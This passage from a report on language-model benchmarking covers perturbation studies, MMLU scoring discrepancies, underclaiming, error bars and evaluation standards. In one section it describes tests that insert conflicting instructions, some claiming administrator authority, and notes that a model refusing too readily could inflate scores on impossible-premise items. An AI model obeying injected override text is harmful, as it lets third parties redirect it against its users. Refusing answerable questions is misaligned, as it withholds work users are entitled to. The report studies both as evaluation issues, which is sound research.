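A language model selected which clauses to keep in the audit, so it may have kept those that language models easily ignore and rejected those that lead them to make errors. Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses, and the two auditors often disagreed, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either selection, but people would have to label the clauses to rule out this bias.

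The kiwi problem isn't very ambiguous, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Gwern's essay had warned against irrelevant details in prompts, since human writers usually mention a detail because it matters. That explains why a model might subtract the five small kiwis and answer 185, but the answer is still wrong.

### Failures that survived screening

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the same 100 problems and checked the altered versions before using them. A language model generated 5,673 candidates. Automatic checks then looked at whether each one kept the original numbers and meaning or, for questions meant to have no answer, whether it was truly unanswerable. The 4,473 that passed included misspellings, new layouts, irrelevant sentences and contradictory instructions. This table shows some of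 the results:

| Model | Original problems | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions | Impossible premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 87% | 7–8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 74% | 7–8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 68% | 69% | 7–8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72% | 73% | 56% | 47% |

The scores for irrelevant sentences and conflicting instructions give more weight to problems whose text changed more. In the impossible-premise column, a success means the model refused to answer or flagged the problem.

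Irrelevant sentences barely hurt o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fits the audited rerun of GSM-NoOp, but they did hurt GPT-4o mini. All four models did worse with conflicting instructions and with impossible premises.

The failures with conflicting instructions are open to dispute. Golsefid added text ranging from a mild suggestion to a command that claimed to come from an administrator, and counted only the answer to the original problem as correct. A developer who wants a model to resist malicious text would agree with that scoring. But if a user ends a message by telling the model to disregard what came before, the model may be right to follow that instruction. The prompt also told three of the models to return only a single number in JSON, a format that left no room to point out the conflict.

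The results on impossible premises are harder to blame on the prompt. The prompt told the models not to invent an answer if a question had a false premise or an impossible scenario, and to explain briefly why they couldn't answer. GPT-3's default prompt had not given it that option. Without these instructions, a person might also calculate the weekly output of a baker who works 30 hours a day, to use an invented example, but a person who had them should object.

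Language models also did much of the checking in this study. GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, graded the replies to the unanswerable questions, and Golsefid recommends comparing a sample of such grades with human ones. The study also appears to have tested only unanswerable questions with the prompt that allowed refusal, so a model that refused everything would have got full marks. Phi-4-mini's 47% may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse. Ordinary problems under the same prompt would have served as controls. All four models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those.

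The other three models refused too rarely for excessive refusal to explain their low scores. They didn't overlook the instruction either, since with the same prompt all four models recognised 92% to 95% of the questions that left out essential information.

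## Which standards did early evaluation lack, and which exist now?

When GPT-3 appeared, few testers varied their prompts, checked their test questions or published their failed attempts. Until about 2019, researchers usually trained a model on a benchmark's practice questions before testing it, so they didn't have to decide how to word a prompt. GPT-3 could attempt a task from a prompt alone, and each research group chose its own wording, settings and scoring rule. Groups often reported the score from one prompt without an estimate of uncertainty, and they seldom released the model's outputs. Marcus and Davis were an exception, publishing all 157 of their tests with every output and setting.

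### One model, three MMLU scores

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU than Meta had reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the software used to run the test. Meta had adapted the program written by MMLU's creators, while the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a shared library from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face ran both on the same questions, along with a third version from HELM, Stanford University's large collection of benchmarks.

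The prompts were nearly identical. Each contained five solved examples and ended with "Answer:". The Harness left out an opening line that named the subject and added the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring rules differed much more:

| Version | How it decided which answer the model gave | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Likeliest of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
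| HELM | The token the model would write next | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| Harness | Likeliest full answer, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

If a model's most likely next token is "Zygote" and the correct letter comes second, the original version counts the answer as correct, but HELM doesn't. The Harness multiplied the probabilities of every token in an answer such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", so the probability of an option's wording could outweigh that of its letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.3, then gives the text after A 0.4 and the text after B 0.9. The products are 0.24 and 0.27, so the Harness records B as the model's answer.

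LLaMA 65B lost 15 points under the Harness version and fell behind Falcon 40B, which it had beaten by 7 or 8 points under the original and HELM versions. GPT-NeoX, which had scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, gained 7 points. No fixed correction could therefore have converted one version's scores into another's. The original and HELM scores differed by at most 2.4 points for each of the eight models tested, probably because the five examples had shown the models that the answer should be a letter.

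A bug may have caused part of the gap. A user wrote in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* that the Harness had a fault in how it split text into tokens, and that a later version of the code would raise LLaMA 65B's score to 63.7%. Volunteers rewrote the Harness's MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model.

As with the extraction error that favoured the Greek-trained model, error bars would not have exposed the problem.

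### Old failures and new models

People also kept citing low scores after better models had appeared. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) used "underclaiming" for academic claims which imply that the best current systems are less capable than they are.

One of Bowman's cases is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang automatically added distracting text to SQuAD, a reading test. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. They cover two of the systems in his table and the harder of the two altered tests.

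| System | Year | Original SQuAD | With distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

XLNet's shortfall on the altered test was about half of ReasoNet's. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". XLNet still lost 20 points to the distracting text, so the weakness remained, but it was much smaller than the 2017 result suggested.

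Because research lags behind model releases, readers can easily end up comparing the failures of old models with the successes of new ones. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have tested with much the same code, scored 96%.

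Adversarially collected test sets are another case. The question writers try each question on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong, so the model scores zero on the finished test whether it answered 95% or 50% of the original questions correctly. Similar models tend to do badly too, whatever their ability. Because people disagree about the right label for some questions, a writer could even assemble a set on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman found papers that cited results on adversarially collected sets as evidence that language models ignore negation. Marcus and Davis caused the same problem by filtering their stories through AI Dungeon, although they warned readers about it.

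Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available one, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

Bowman presented underclaiming mainly as an overreaction to hype. One reader agreed with his criticism of the papers but doubted that explanation, because academics also underclaim in fields that have no hype to resist. Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to make the existing ones look bad. Jia and Liang's result, for instance, often appears in papers that go on to offer a fix. Others just repeat an outdated description. Another reader pointed to the paper on Delphi, a model trained to make ethical judgements. The paper's abstract contrasted Delphi's 91% with 52% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples. Bowman accepted much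 of this and said his framing had been a little too charitable to some of the researchers.

### Shared tests, outputs and error bars

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) set out four criteria for a sound benchmark. A good score should mean that a model is good at the task in general, the labels should be correct and unambiguous, the test should be large enough to detect real differences between models, and it should reveal harmful social biases without rewarding them. Bowman and Dahl argued that most benchmarks failed these criteria, and that collecting questions adversarially did not address the causes. Because the criteria concern only the questions and labels, a benchmark could meet all four and still produce three different scores for LLaMA.

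Stanford launched HELM in 2022 to give models a common set of tests. The HELM paper reports that developers had previously tested their models on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios (its main combinations of task and subject), and that some prominent models had no scenario in common. Stanford raised the average to 96.0% by running 30 models itself under the same conditions.

Developers could still use other methods in their own announcements. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes them for reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting. For example, Google compared a Gemini Ultra score that relied on written-out reasoning with a GPT-4 score from an ordinary few-shot prompt. Stanford responded by running the models with simple standardized prompts and publishing every prompt and prediction, so readers can find extraction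 errors themselves. A single standard prompt may still suit some models better than others.

The Evaluation Harness similarly gave research groups shared test code, so they no longer had to write their own. This removed many accidental differences between their tests. But a fault in shared code affects everyone who uses it, as LLaMA's MMLU scores and the later rescoring of 3,751 models on MATH-Hard both showed.

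In 2023, Burnell and colleagues called in *Science* for researchers to publish results for each item instead of only an average. Two models that both score 80% may fail on the same questions or on completely different ones, and readers can't tell which from the average. Item-level results also let other people check the answer key for errors on questions that strong models miss.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic explained how to report the uncertainty in a score. One of his recommendations was to compare models question by question. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 78%. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

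$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{1000}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck. Now suppose they answered the same questions, with only A right on 4% of them and only B right on 2%. The standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 - 0.02^2}{1000}} \approx 0.008$$

and the lead is more than 2.5 times as large. The second calculation needs the item-level results that Burnell and colleagues had asked for.

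### What benchmark papers report

These proposals had only a limited effect on the papers that introduce new benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each paper defined, tested and scored the ability it claimed to measure.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
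|---|---|
| Define the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Offer evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compare with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use exact matching for at least some scoring | 81.3% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, so about 37% of all the papers had a definition that other researchers might reject. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, including some of the ones developers cite most often.

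Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Several of its points directly address spurious failures: testing how much a required answer format affects the score, validating the program that extracts answers, verifying every item, and examining whether errors come from the ability being tested or from something else. They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid. But the problems also require arithmetic, and GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to handle it. Bean and colleagues would build a calculator into the benchmark, so that scores don't depend on whether testers provide one. They noted that GSM8K's creators had not analysed the models' errors.

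A well-documented test can still measure the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different abilities.

Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as with benchmarks of their own kind. In some cases, a shared answer format or task structure predicted agreement better than a shared concept, as one would expect if format affects scores. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported bias test, were closer to those on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests, so a poor result on it may reflect weak reasoning.

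Disagreement between two tests doesn't alone prove that either is invalid, because they can use different but reasonable definitions of "bias". Agreement between capability tests is ambiguous too, since better overall training may improve a model's results on all of them. Desai and colleagues used only one temperature and no solved examples. They released their item-level results for others to check.

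### Official guidance in 2026

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Adoption is voluntary. The comment period ended on March 31, and in July a group of government institutes was still citing the initial draft.

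NIST's February report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. Suppose a model gives the same answers every time and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 80%. Its accuracy on similar questions is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. The report's statistical model also estimates the difficulty of each question, which can help reviewers find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted which questions were difficult for 22 language models.

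The most detailed advice on running a test comes from the institutes that cited NIST's draft. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes bodies from the US, the UK, the EU and seven other countries. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to score every model by the same rules but allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also advises them to develop prompts on one set of items and report the score on another, and suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for development. With a 200-item benchmark, this could leave only 40 items for the final score, and a result of 80% would then be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The network therefore calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more.

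It also recommends running small trials, keeping complete logs and reading the transcripts of failed attempts. Testers should compare early results with published scores to catch a provider serving a degraded version of a model. That check would have flagged LLaMA's MMLU result immediately, but it would miss a fault that also affected the published score.

Other schemes are at an earlier stage. In 2025, NIST outlined a general standard for AI testing that would fit with international ISO/IEC standards. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own needs, with comments open until October 6. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST has also begun testing models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and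 text. Hiding the data mainly prevents undeserved passes, but it also makes faulty items harder for outsiders to find.

### Which faults would these standards catch?

| Fault | HELM's published prompts and outputs | Bean and colleagues' checklist | International Network's guidance | NIST AI 800-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky prompt | Makes the prompt visible, but uses one | Include variations that models are known to be sensitive to | Tune prompts on separate items and record each change | No |
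| Answer extraction | Readers can rescore the outputs | Validate the extraction program | Check scores against human judgements on a sample | No |
| Wrong or ambiguous items | Readers can inspect them | Verify every item | Inspect items where possible | Difficulty estimates can flag suspects |
| Poor human baseline | No | Not on the checklist | Use a validated, statistically sound baseline | No |
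| Software faults | Shared code prevents some and spreads others | Error analysis may reveal them | Trial runs, logs, failed transcripts, comparison with published scores | No |
| Status | Voluntary practice | Recommendation | Recommendation | Research report |

Current standards cover human baselines least well. A statistically sound baseline can still be unfair if the people received training and feedback and the model received neither, as in the nested-sentence comparison. The International Network's guidance leaves most questions about agents to other documents, including METR's protocol and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, both of which are also voluntary.

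Europe comes closest to requiring evaluation standards. According to the International Network, evaluations under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have internal validity, generalise beyond the test conditions and be reproducible. A test that misses correct answers because its extraction program is broken lacks internal validity, so in principle the rule covers most of the faults in the table. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that sign commit themselves to it. The EU's AI Act is binding and obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance. An academic who publishes a claim that a model can't reason has no comparable obligation, beyond whatever a journal or conference asks for.
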